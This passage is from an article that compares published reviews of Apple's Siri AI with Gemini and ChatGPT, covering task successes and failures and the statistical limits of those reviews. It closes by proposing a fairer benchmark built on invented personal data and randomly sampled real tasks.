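- Gemini on a Samsung phone had ordered him a coffee and a doughnut through the delivery app DoorDash, from a single command. It took more than two minutes. Siri AI couldn't place the order at all.

Siri AI did better with everyday tasks. It created calendar events from emails as well as Gemini did, and it correctly looked up the car figures. It identified things well through the camera, such as a weed in his garden, but often had trouble with follow-up questions.

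In Android Authority's test, by contrast, Siri AI followed a deliberately confusing conversation about weather forecasts and historical trivia. That conversation involved only words. After a photo, Siri AI also has to remember what was in the picture, which it may do less well. Each reviewer tried only a few conversations, so the difference could also be chance.

The food order is better evidence than most single failures because it failed for lack of a connection, so Siri AI would have failed every time the reviewer asked. The problem also lasted beyond the beta, since Apple won't accept apps with the new custom actions until spring 2027. But the failure is little evidence about the language model, because Siri AI might have understood the order perfectly and still been unable to place it.

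The iPhone does have AI photo editing tools, such as Extend, which adds to a picture beyond its edges, and Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects. But the reviewer whose edit failed wanted to edit the photo by asking Siri, as he could already do with Gemini.

### Convenience and accuracy

TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* (2026) is more favourable to Apple. The reviewer used test versions on a MacBook Neo and two iPads for six weeks, often giving Gemini the same prompt. At first he distrusted the Siri app because it had no menu for choosing a model, and he couldn't tell whether he was getting the best answer. He changed his mind after he installed iOS 27 on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, because he already swiped down to search dozens of times a day and the same gesture now brought up Siri AI.

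He found Gemini on Android less consistent. The search bar on a Pixel's home screen opens Google Search and its AI summaries, not Gemini. Even after he set the power button of a Pixel 10 Pro XL to open Gemini, he kept getting a message to enable the microphone. While he was writing the article, Google told him that Gemini had replaced the older Google Assistant on his compatible devices, so some of these problems may not have lasted.

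In *The New Siri AI*, the reviewer asks Siri trivia questions first because this is easier than opening ChatGPT, and uses Calendar and Reminders more because Siri AI makes entries so easy to add. This is evidence that convenience affects what people use, but not evidence about accuracy, because the article doesn't report how the two assistants' answers compared, even though the reviewer had many pairs of them.

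None of the three comparisons gave ChatGPT the same tasks. Tom's Guide mentions ChatGPT only as something the reviewer had used before. Cult of Mac did ask both Siri and ChatGPT where a singer was playing, and both got it wrong, but one question isn't enough to rank them.

### Where the reviewers agree

Most reviewers who discuss everyday tasks say Siri AI is good at them, including quick questions, calendar entries and finding things in messages. They also like having it built into the phone. Siri AI does worse at making things, such as an edited photo, an infographic or an article in a particular style. *The New Siri AI* adds that Siri AI can see the screen but can't operate it, while Claude and Codex on a Mac will move the pointer and run commands until a job is done.

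Reviewers can agree on all of this and still recommend different assistants. Suppose Siri AI succeeds at 90% of everyday tasks and 30% of creative ones, while Gemini succeeds at 75% and 80%. If *w* is the share of someone's requests that are everyday tasks, the overall success rates are 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*) for Siri AI and 75*w* + 80(1 − *w*) for Gemini. Siri AI is therefore the better choice when everyday tasks, such as setting reminders and checking the calendar, make up more than about 77% of requests. Someone who edits photos for a third of their requests would do better with Gemini.

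These reviews can't establish how often Siri AI succeeds. If it fails at a task half the time, a reviewer who tries the task once has a 50% chance of seeing it work. Ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Reviewers also choose tasks that interest them or make good articles, so even a long list of results may not match ordinary use.

### After the release

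All the comparisons with Gemini used betas, and Apple kept changing the software over the summer. By August, PhoneArena's writer thought Siri AI had improved greatly since June and gave detailed answers on almost every topic, but still recommended another AI app when Siri's answer couldn't be trusted.

Viticci's and Persaud's reviews of the released version describe similar strengths and weaknesses.

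Pogue's trial of 125 requests, with an 80% success rate, is closer to a measurement. If exactly 100 requests worked, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance but not for how he chose the requests. The success rate also doesn't show how many failures were misunderstandings, false answers or actions Siri AI couldn't complete.

Apple's own evaluations used far more systematic grading, but compared the new models only with Apple's older ones.

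### A test that would settle the comparison

A fair test would give every assistant the same invented person's data. The testers could write several thousand emails, messages and calendar entries for this person and load them onto an iPhone and an Android phone. Having written the data, they would know the right answer to every question. They could include difficult cases, such as a cancelled hotel booking, and questions whose answers aren't in the data. Others could also repeat the test without seeing anyone's private mail.

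The tasks should come from real use. For two weeks, volunteers could record everything they ask an assistant, and the testers could draw tasks at random from those records before trying any of them. The records would also show how common everyday and creative requests are, so readers could weight the results by their own habits.

ChatGPT is hard to compare with Siri AI because it can't search an iPhone's messages. Testers could run each task twice, once with the assistant as people normally use it and once with the necessary messages pasted into the prompt. If ChatGPT failed the first time and succeeded the second, the cause would be lack of access rather than a weak model. The same method would show whether Gemini lost the restaurant task because it couldn't find the message or couldn't use the information in it.

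For each attempt, the testers would record separately whether the assistant understood the request, whether its answer was true and whether it completed the action. They would verify actions by checking the calendar or sent messages rather than relying on the assistant's reply. Graders should read the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, and they should score wrong actions lower than honest refusals.

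The number of tasks matters too. Suppose one assistant succeeds where the other fails on 20% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 10%, giving the first a 10-point lead. With 50 tasks, the margin of error on that lead would be about 15 points, too large to reliably show which assistant was ahead. With 300 tasks, it would be about 6 points, small enough to show that the first was ahead.

Each task would also need several attempts, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The testers would have to spread the attempts over many days, or they might reach Siri AI's daily limit on advanced requests partway through. They should repeat the test on an iPhone without Core Advanced and on a free iCloud account, since many owners have one or both.

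Assistants change so quickly that the results could be out of date within months. Publishing the tasks would let others repeat the test on new versions, but would also let companies tune their assistants to those tasks. The testers could publish half the tasks and keep the other half secret for the next round.
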